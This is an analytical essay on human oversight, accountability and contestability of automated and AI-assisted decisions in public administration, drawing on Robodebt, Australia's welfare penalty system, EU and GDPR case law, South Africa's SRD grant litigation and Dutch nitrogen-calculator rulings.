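The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers using the Polish system had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The low override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the advisers or the system made the decisions.

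The EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers accepted VioGén's assessment in 95% of cases, so they overrode it in 5%. An override rate combines good corrections with bad ones:

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

A supervisor can't tell from override rates alone whether officers are correcting a system's errors. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer who overrides all the wrong results and no others has an override rate of 5% and leaves no errors. An officer who overrides 5% of results at random has the same override rate but leaves an error rate of 9.5%, almost double the system's own.

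A target for overrides would make this worse, because an officer can meet it by changing results at random. As a measure of automation bias, agreement rates have the same weakness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but agreement is a sign of bias only when the AI is wrong or when people haven't considered whether it might be.

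### Green's case against human-oversight policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He uses "oversight" to mean human judgement on individual cases, such as a judge deciding whether to accept a risk score.

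His first criticism is that the evidence doesn't support these policies. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage the use of token reviewers, and he thinks giving reviewers discretion doesn't solve the problem because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. He also doubts the usual methods for making human involvement meaningful, since explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check.

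He traces part of the difficulty to a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool that it wouldn't trust to decide alone and answer objections by pointing to the official who reviews its output. That official may also take the blame when something goes wrong. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk assessment called COMPAS in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a tool is useful only if it can change some sentences, so it needs to be good enough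 to do that.

His conclusion is right, but he overstates the contradiction in the court's position. A score can influence a sentence without determining it, just as a probation officer's report can. The court's approach is weak because it relied on judges to give the score the right weight without evidence that they could.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision before using one. The more discretion the decision needs, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the weaker the case for using it. Green doesn't want to remove human reviewers, but if officials are to oversee the system, the agency would also have to show that they can do so effectively and that the algorithm improves decisions. It would test the arrangement in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it, and keep monitoring it after launch. The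 public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case before the system went live. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveillance technology already needs city council approval in roughly this way.

Green is right that the agency should have to prove its case, because it chooses the system and has the data. But an agency can meet one of his two tests and fail the other. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study made far better decisions with a good chatbot than without one, but they were poor at noticing when it was wrong. An agency with results like these could justify giving its staff the chatbot, but it couldn't tell the public that staff would catch the chatbot's mistakes.

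### Time, practice and planted errors

The EDPS shares much of Green's scepticism but thinks agencies can improve human oversight. It asks them to give reviewers enough time, relevant expertise, a clear interface and freedom to disagree without fear of consequences. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but management targets rewarded them for issuing notices quickly, an incentive that better software would have done little to change.

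Training can help if reviewers practise on cases where the system failed. Some research suggests that this reduces automation bias, though Green points out that it doesn't eliminate it.

Explanations help less consistently. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants using machine-learning recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, their choices got worse. But in the parole experiment, explanations about fairness made the joint decisions fairer. An agency should therefore test the explanations it plans to use.

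A more promising measure is to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the system's output. She then can't simply adopt its answer, and the agency learns what she would have decided alone. But she has to work through the whole file, so the system no longer saves her much time. The measure suits refusals and other serious decisions better than routine payments.

A system can also withhold its output when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. A study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed a condition that was present. A disability agency that tried it would need to check whether officers were more likely to refuse valid claims when the system gave no output.

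The EDPS also discusses adding a second reviewer. If she sees the first reviewer's decision, it may influence her much as the machine's output can. Having two people decide separately avoids this but costs more. Checking a sample of cases is cheaper, but it usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and nobody corrects the errors outside the sample.

Airport X-ray scanners occasionally insert the image of a fictional weapon into the scan of a real bag and immediately show the screener whether she spotted it. A benefit agency could measure review directly in a similar way, by mixing invented claims with known answers into officers' work.

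Suppose the disability agency plants 200 wrong recommendations and 200 correct ones. Officers fix 60 of the wrong ones and overturn 4 of the correct ones, so *c* is 30% and *f* is 2%. If a separate audit puts the system's error rate at 10%, review reduces it to 8.8%. The agency could then decide whether a reduction of 1.2 percentage points justifies the cost of review, or whether the money would be better spent on improving the system. It would have to make the planted errors as subtle as real ones, or the test would overstate how well officers catch errors.

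### Accuracy and authority

This arithmetic works only if each case has a right answer. When the agency head has discretion to backdate a payment, an official who overrides the system's proposed date hasn't necessarily corrected an error or made one, so *c* and *f* have no clear meaning. Evaluative standards cause a similar difficulty. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that automation bias is hard to prove where people dispute what the unbiased outcome would have been, as they often do about fairness in hiring.

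Poor overrides are also evidence that reviewers have authority. The American judges who kept defendants in jail against a tool's advice had effective authority over the outcome, even if they used it badly. Their record is a good argument for changing who decides or constraining how they decide, but it doesn't show that they had handed their decisions to the tool. An agency could improve its accuracy by telling officers never to depart from a good system, but that would leave the officers with no authority.

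Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides had only formal authority over the categories. Gosciak's caseworkers were free to reject any suggestion, but that freedom was of little use on questions where they couldn't recognise a wrong one. Officials in that position need better information or more time to really determine the outcome.

Green and Chen found that risk assessments lead people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, often without realising it. A judge has to balance the risk that a defendant will reoffend against the defendant's liberty. If a score shifts that balance, she may read the whole file and reach her own conclusion while still applying priorities that the tool's designers encouraged. Neither an error rate nor a record of her overrides would reveal this. An agency could test for this effect by giving similar cases to officials with and without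 the score and comparing what they treat as important.

*Better together* (2025) describes involving people in AI decisions as a normative and political choice, which societies might still make even if machines could do all the overseeing. This is a fair reason to keep an official whom the legislature has named as the decision-maker, whatever her error rate. But if the law already allows a system to decide, and an agency adds a reviewer and tells the public that she is there to catch the system's errors, the agency should be able to show that she corrects more errors than she introduces.

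## Who answers for a decision shaped by AI

It may still seem worth leaving decisions with an official who corrects few of an AI system's errors, because the public then has someone to hold responsible when a decision is wrong. This reason doesn't depend on whether the official decides well.

### The argument from accountability

Mark Bovens, who described the system-level bureaucracy with Stavros Zouridis, later complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines the term narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

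If a claimant disputes the refusal of her disability claim, the actor who has to answer for the decision might be the agency head, and the forum that asks the questions might be a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee. Publishing the agency's algorithm would help the forum but would not amount to accountability, because nobody would have to answer questions about it. The consequences for the actor can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't enforce anything, but parliament can put pressure on the minister.

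An argument for human deciders can be built on this definition:

1. Whoever exercises public power over a person must be accountable for it.
2. A computer can't be accountable.
3. An organisation can't answer for what its computer did unless a person decided the case.
4. So a person must decide each case.

Premise 2 still holds for language models, but only barely. A model can explain a refusal and answer a committee's questions, but it faces no consequences if the committee rejects its answers.

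Premise 3 is much weaker. Bovens expressly allows the actor to be an organisation, and agencies already answer for things that no individual decided, such as a backlog. Suppose the disability agency uses the five-question form, and a program refuses a claimant because she gave two "no" answers and the threshold is three. The agency can tell a court why she lost and defend the threshold. If the court rejects that defence, the agency can pay her and change the form. An officer who decided the claim from memory and instinct might give a worse explanation.

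The premise is stronger when an opaque model applies an open-ended legal standard, because the agency may then be unable to explain why a particular claimant lost. An officer could explain the outcome only if they had weighed the evidence themselves, rather than accepting the model's recommendation without reading the file. The argument therefore supports requiring an officer only if that officer has effective authority over the decision.

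It is also hard to make an organisation bear the consequences of a bad decision. An agency that loses in court pays with public money, and the people who chose the threshold may have left. This is a reason to make particular people answer for the design of a system, but not to have a person decide every claim.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the argument because it removed officials from most decisions about welfare debts and was unlawful. According to the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, before the scheme began the Department of Human Services compared the income that recipients had declared with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and,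 if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details.

Robodebt started with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. It first targeted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The department wrote to recipients telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided their income evenly between the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit they had received.

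The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and spends the second half on benefits with no earnings. If her employer's figure covers the whole year, averaging puts her earnings at A$1,000 every fortnight. The system then bills her for benefits she received in months when she earned nothing.

Recipients had to prove the system wrong, sometimes about work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. It also added a 10% penalty to debts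 without evidence that the person had failed to report anything.

By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. Not everyone paid, and SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that A$721 million was wrongfully taken from around 400,000 people. The government's statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The 2015 budget forecast that the package containing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that it cost the government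 A$565 million.

### Missing officials or an unlawful policy

The Commission blamed the harm partly on automation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes it as writing that "removing the human element" was a key factor. An officer who contacted an employer could find out which fortnights someone had worked. Manual reviews also took time, which limited how many people a bad method could affect.

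The department ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015 with the same flaw as the automated one. When someone didn't respond, staff still raised a debt by averaging the employer's annual figure. Averaging without other evidence was unlawful whether a person or a program did it. An officer could have prevented an unlawful debt only if free to reject the average and look for better evidence, and the policy was designed to avoid that expense.

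People also made the policy, and they had received warnings about it. In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would need to change, and Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that they should work on the changes. By 3 March a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the department would keep assessing income in the same way. Cabinet approved the scheme.

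The Commission found that officials had little interest in whether the scheme was legal and were very willing to oblige ministers who wanted savings. It also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. These people had effective authority over the debts because they chose the rule that produced them.

The policy behind Robodebt was therefore unlawful in itself. Removing the officers made the scheme much larger and took away people who might have noticed individual mistakes. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) fit this reading, since none of the 57 it listed would require a person to make each decision. On automation, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also said agencies should give people a clear path to review,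 explain in plain language how a system works, and let independent experts examine its rules and algorithms. Other recommendations would attach legal advice to budget proposals, so that Cabinet would see any warning that a scheme needed new legislation.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. That count seems to leave out a proposal the Commission didn't number, which would have stopped the government from keeping a document secret merely because it was a Cabinet document. The change would have been very useful to a parliamentary committee trying to find out who had dropped the legal warning.

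### Who faced consequences

Several forums could have stopped Robodebt early. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an agency's decision with its own, ruled against averaging in numerous cases. But the department kept using it for everyone else. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal could question and judge, but its judgements had almost no consequences beyond the case before it. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to a timeline in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

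Consequences for individuals took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption commission's head had engaged in misconduct, because he had ties to one of the six and had not adequately withdrawn from the decision (Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* gives this history). The investigation began in April 2025.

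The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made during the investigation were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

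Both findings concern misleading the people who were supposed to examine the scheme, rather than deciding a recipient's debt, so a rule that a named officer must decide each case would not have covered this conduct. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes the Greens' complaint that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free". The complaint is too strong, because their reputations suffered, but nobody has faced a criminal penalty.

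### Automated welfare penalties after Robodebt

The consistent legal framework still did not exist in April 2026, as Chaney noted in *Safeguards Are Urgently Needed to Prevent a Robodebt Repeat*. By then the government was dealing with a second set of unlawful welfare decisions. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as job searches and appointments, and those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason can lose their payments. Until 2022, the statute required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment in certain cases. Parliament then made this discretionary, so that somebody had to consider the person's circumstances first.

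Nobody changed the computer system to match, so it kept cancelling payments automatically. 964 people unlawfully lost their income support before the department's secretary paused these cancellations in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system then automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the Act.

This is a better example than Robodebt of what goes wrong when no human makes the decision. Under Robodebt, even an official could not lawfully have raised a debt from averaging alone. Here, the legislature had given officials the authority to decide, and an official could lawfully have cancelled some of the 964 payments after considering whether to do so. The software removed that step.

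On 26 October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations restarted two kinds of penalty. It can again cancel payments to people who don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. The cancellations are made under the same section as the 45 that went ahead in 2024. In August the department's secretary had said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) that these penalties would return only after IT changes, testing and better guidance for decision-makers.

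Sources disagree about how much human involvement the restarted penalties have. Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, calls them automated, and the Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that the department can cancel payments "without human oversight". Duggan's statement doesn't call the restarted penalties automated, but it links "enhanced human decision making" to the penalties still on hold, which include the discretionary cancellations behind the 964 cases. He expects those to resume in early 2027.

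That order makes some sense if the restarted penalties require little judgment, but people can fail to reconnect for reasons a computer won't know about, such as a stay in hospital. The department says people can keep their payments if they give a valid reason, so the quality of the process depends on whether somebody hears that reason in time. Many payments could be at stake. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause.

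### Blaming the person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish drew mainly on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where early accounts focused on the mistakes of pilots and operators.

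An officer who approves sixty recommendations a day can easily end up taking the blame for a system's error. Suppose the disability system wrongly refuses a claimant, and a journalist finds out. The officer's name is on the letter, and she could have opened the file, so the agency disciplines her and announces extra training. This seems to meet Bovens's definition of accountability, since an actor has answered to a forum and faced consequences. But she can't explain the system's score, and disciplining her doesn't change the threshold that led to the refusal, so the system will keep making the same error.

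Green has a similar worry about reviewers. But an officer who had an hour for each file and never opened any of them deserves blame. Blame should depend on effective authority, so an inquiry has to examine the officer's time, training and pressure from management before considering who signed the decision.

In the Robodebt case, the Royal Commission looked for responsibility well above the front line. It heard from 115 witnesses in public hearings and had more than 958,000 documents. A claimant with an ordinary complaint gets no inquiry on that scale, and the officer's signature may be her only evidence of who was responsible.

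### When too many people are responsible

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands". When enough people contribute to an outcome, each can truthfully say that somebody else made the important choice. In Robodebt, one department designed the scheme, another had the legal advice, and Cabinet approved a proposal that left the advice out. The present government says former ministers bear "ultimate responsibility". SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption inquiry found that shortcomings in the departments explained Morrison's failure to realise the advice was misleading. These two positions are compatible, because a minister can be politically responsible for a scheme without having acted corruptly.

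The penalties for jobseekers involve even more organisations. The employment department sets the policy, Services Australia cuts the payments, and outsourced employment services set most of the tasks and at some stages decide whether a person had a valid excuse. The Ombudsman found that the department had not properly consulted Services Australia about the 2022 amendment, and that neither agency had caught the mistake in its quality checks. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, recommended closer oversight of the decisions these employment services make.

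When an agency uses commercial AI, the vendor may treat the inner workings of its model as a trade secret. A deeming clause still makes one person legally responsible for the decision, but an agency head who has to explain a refusal must collect the explanation from her policy team, her technicians and the vendor. If the contract doesn't entitle her to the vendor's explanation, she can accept responsibility for the refusal but can't explain much of it. Before buying the system, an agency should settle what the vendor must explain and who approves changes to the system.

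### Holding the institution to account

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, focus on the system and the institution that runs it. They count at least 55 automated systems that the UK government uses and argue that Parliament and the courts "appear outmoded" for scrutinising them. Code can carry out a policy much as legislation does, but it doesn't go through the procedures that make legislation public and open to debate. People therefore tend to learn about a system after it has harmed someone.

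They propose two remedies. The government would have to assess each system's impact during its design or before buying it. In judicial review, the duty of candour would extend to auditing the algorithm, so that the court would learn how the system works and what data it relies on. Their definition of automated decision-making includes systems that only recommend an outcome, so an agency could not avoid these duties by having an official sign the results.

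Robodebt is a hard test for both remedies. The government's lawyers did, in effect, assess averaging in advance and warned against it, but the warning then disappeared from the proposal. An assessment helps only if it reaches someone outside the agency who can reject the proposal, which is why Green wants the public or an elected body to approve an agency's case. A stronger duty of candour would have helped once somebody sued, but the scheme had already run for about four years when the Federal Court ruled. An independent auditor could have exposed the problem within months by comparing a few hundred averaged debts with the recipients' payslips.

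Parliament might have been the most effective forum. The Commission thought a law permitting averaging would have faced opposition in Parliament and among the public, because it would have changed people's entitlements years after they were paid. The government avoided that debate because the proposal falsely claimed that no legislation was needed.

Scrutiny of institutions can fail too. In the case of the penalties for jobseekers, the employment department's secretary missed a legal duty for four years, with no serious consequences for anyone. The 2022 legislation required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for the use of technology in decisions. The framework still did not exist in August 2025, and the Ombudsman had to recommend that the secretary comply with the law. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Assuring integrity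 Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses after the two penalties had resumed.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney concludes that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better and have some untested potential against systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, likewise wrote that lasting change in the public service would depend on the will of the government of the day.

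Institutions also need someone to tell them when a system is going wrong. The Commission recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff about new programs and give them better ways to report problems. Staff who handle claims may see the same odd refusal three times in a week, long before it shows up in an annual audit. They can notice this without deciding every claim, but they have to read some of the files, and managers have to act on their reports.

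## How people can challenge an automated decision

People often notice a mistake in a decision about them before the agency does, because they know things about their lives that aren't in its records. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, dispute it and get it changed. If this ability were strong enough, an agency might not need an official to make the initial decision.

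### Five steps from refusal to remedy

Suppose a disability agency refuses a woman's claim because an AI summary of her file left out a letter from her sister, who helps her wash and cook. She has to complete five steps to get the refusal corrected.

1. She has to learn that software played a part. If the refusal doesn't mention the summary, she will probably assume that an officer read the letter and found it unconvincing. She may send in another medical report, which doesn't address the problem.
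2. She needs reasons. A letter saying that her condition does not "substantially limit" daily life gives her the result, but not the agency's mistaken belief that she cooks without help.
3. She has to be able to put her case. Discovering the omission does her little good if the appeal form doesn't accept evidence.
4. She has to reach someone who can change the result. A reviewer who can only ask the system for a new summary may get the same omission again.
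5. She needs a remedy that comes in time and lasts. If she wins after fourteen months, she has had to live without the money until then. If the agency doesn't fix the summaries, her next reassessment may go wrong in the same way.

Even if four people in five get past each step, only about a third get past all five.

### Finding out that a system was used

Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people that it does and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (Williams, 2022) explains that the organisation must do this without waiting for a request, usually when it collects the data, and that people can also ask later. But neither these rights nor the safeguards in Britain's article 22C apply if an officer was meaningfully involved in the decision.

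According to Ferrari Zumbini, French law requires a public body to tell people when it bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing. If they ask, the body must explain the system's rules and disclose the source code. French courts don't accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse when the algorithm affects individual rights. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court similarly gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills.

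Source code is more useful to an organisation with programmers than to someone who can't pay her electricity bill, but the organisation may find an error that affects thousands of people. The organisation would learn much less from the code of a machine-learning system, whose behaviour depends mostly on its training. Rights to information can also have no practical effect. China's data protection law imposes transparency duties on public authorities, but Ferrari Zumbini reports no case in which a citizen has used a court to obtain information about an authority's algorithm.

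### Legal reasons and causal explanations

A legal reason connects the facts of a case to the law. In the disability example, the agency would state what it found about washing and cooking, and why it thought this fell short of a substantial limit. A causal explanation describes how the system reached its output, including the data it used and how much weight it gave each item.

One can argue that claimants need only the legal reason for a decision. Nobody expects an officer to explain a refusal by describing her brain activity. Claimants want to know whether the law supports the refusal, and a list of a model's billions of parameters wouldn't tell them. European legal systems generally require officials to give legal reasons. In Denmark, for example, the reasons must set out the main facts and legal grounds of the particular case, and they must be true. On this view, an agency that uses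 AI should have to meet only the same standard.

This is right about the parameters, but it assumes that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the result. Suppose an agency refuses the claimant because of a risk score based partly on her postcode, and a language model then writes a letter saying that her medical evidence was too weak. The letter might be legally sound, yet the agency would have granted the same claim from another address. To discover this, she needs to know which data the system used and what would have changed the outcome. The Danish requirement of truth also supports giving her this information, since a justification composed afterwards is not the true reason for the decision.

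English courts don't ordinarily let an official who had to give reasons when making a decision add new ones after a challenge begins. Sales thinks courts should in principle be more flexible about automated decisions, because demanding immediate reasons could make a system slower. But he thinks judges should still examine late reasons carefully, especially when the responsible official can't personally explain the result. That flexibility seems riskier now that a model can write a persuasive justification in seconds. An agency can save the system's inputs and outputs at little cost, and a court should expect it to have done so.

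### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and article 86

The leading European case on explanations began with a phone contract for €10 a month. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts that an Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that the agency owed her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the Vienna court that had to enforce this ruling was unsure what the agency had to disclose. The Vienna court thought she should receive at least the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score, according to cdbf.ch, a Swiss website on financial law.

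In February 2025 the CJEU held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Providing the algorithm alone is not a clear enough explanation. The CJEU suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

It also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had cited in refusing to explain OQ's score. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically exclude the customer's right to information whenever a trade secret is involved.

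The suggestion about different data suits the five-question disability form well. The agency could tell the claimant that she gave two "no" answers and needed three. With a language model, it could similarly rerun her file with the sister's letter included, without needing to understand how the model works. The model's answers might vary, so the agency would need to repeat the test. It would also have to choose which changes to report, and could leave out an awkward factor it wanted to hide.

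The judgment concerns the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions, so it may not help someone whose officer seriously considered the recommendation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would fill part of this gap, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. But a tool that only summarises files may not count as high-risk because it is a preparatory aid, in which case the claimant in the example would get no explanation under article 86.

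*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, summarises the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. This probably delays the right in Article 86 too. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, so the later date is more realistic.

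### South Africa's appeal without evidence

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who can't support themselves. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. From April 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency checked applicants against government databases and asked banks whether an applicant's account had received more than a set amount. Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to Twala (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

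The bank check treated every deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that the money might have been a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. She couldn't upload an explanation with her application, and the rules barred any evidence on appeal that she hadn't supplied with the application, so she never had a chance to explain the deposit.

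In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria held this appeal rule unconstitutional. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow, and the Treasury argued that a wider one could deal with wrongful exclusions. But Twala thought the delay between application and appeal would still harm applicants. He also struck down the online-only rule and both kinds of check, calling the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable.

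The judgment doesn't rule out all automated bank checks, and a better check adopted to prevent fraud might be lawful. Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but he concluded that the government was using these checks to exclude eligible people and save money.

Twala gave the government permission to appeal the January 2025 ruling because the case was so complex and serious, allAfrica reports. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one judge questioned an online-only system for applicants who can't afford a phone. Three months later the court had still not given judgment, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends a court order in South Africa, so the people who won in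 January 2025 were still waiting.

The organisations that brought the case say the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from one side of the litigation, but a very high failure rate would be unsurprising if appellants couldn't submit evidence.

### Merits review and judicial review of a faulty system

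A tribunal that conducts merits review can decide the disability claim again. If it finds the sister's letter persuasive, it can grant the support without finding out why the letter was missing from the summary. This is usually the quickest way for the claimant to get her money. But the faulty tool stays in use, just as Robodebt's averaging continued after the tribunal rejected it in individual cases. A reviewer may also have to follow the same rules as the system, as in Australian aged care.

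In judicial review, a court checks whether the agency followed a fair procedure, stayed within its powers and reached a reasonable result. If the judge finds that the agency ignored the letter, she will usually set the refusal aside and send the claim back to the agency, which could refuse it again. But the judge can also hold that the agency may not decide claims from these summaries at all, which would protect other claimants whose evidence the summaries leave out.

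When the fault is in the system, a claimant may need a tribunal to get her money and a court to stop the error from recurring. Once she has the money, she has little reason to pay for a court case. Organisations keep their interest in the system after one person's claim succeeds, which is probably why they brought the South African and Spanish cases.

### What a claimant has to prove

Judicial review suits disputes about law that a judge can settle from documents. A claimant challenging an automated system may need to see its code, and Sales expects that courts will sometimes have to restrict access to a small group to protect commercial secrets. Claimants will also need design documents and training manuals, which can show what the agency wanted the system to do. Each side may need experts, and the judge may have to hear them cross-examined, which would be slow and expensive.

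A claimant normally has at most three months to start a case. If she is refused in January and first learns in June that a summarising tool was used in the decision, she is too late unless the court gives her more time. Sales thinks courts should be more willing to extend the deadline. He would also apply the duty of candour before a case begins, because a claimant needs information about the system to persuade a judge that she has an arguable case.

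A harder question is whether a claimant must prove that the whole system is flawed. A system might get 2% of all disability claims wrong but 80% of the unusual ones. If the court considers the system as a whole, the agency will probably win because the overall error rate is low, even when the claimant's own case is one of the unusual ones. Williams similarly argues that the right measure of accuracy depends on which errors are most serious.

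English law gives limited help to a person challenging an automated decision. In *A* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a policy can be unlawful if one can see from the outset that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. A judge can apply this test to a written policy by reading it, but nobody can read a machine-learning model that way. The model's faults tend to show up in statistics, and the court warned that judges are poorly equipped to assess the risk of unfairness statistically.

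Sales suggests that when there are signs of a systemic problem, the agency should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's case. This is sensible because the agency has the records. But someone has to notice the signs first, and a refused claimant usually sees only her own refusal. Sales would have courts group similar cases, which could reveal patterns that are not visible in a single file.

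### The Dutch nitrogen calculator and Houston's teacher scores

Dutch courts have required authorities to publish the basis of an automated calculation before anyone sues. Environmental groups had challenged permits for livestock farms near protected nature areas. The authorities had relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on such areas. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, held that people who can't check the choices, data and assumptions behind such a program are at an unfair disadvantage in court. It therefore required the government to publish them fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. The court repeated this in July 2018, in a case about a motorway link near Rotterdam. Ferrari Zumbini notes that Dutch case law extends the duty to the personal inputs that the algorithm processes.

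Publication lets people challenge a calculator's assumptions as well as its arithmetic, which can be correct even when an assumption is unsound. In 2019 the Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme that AERIUS supported, because it allowed permits based on future improvements to nature that were not certain to happen.

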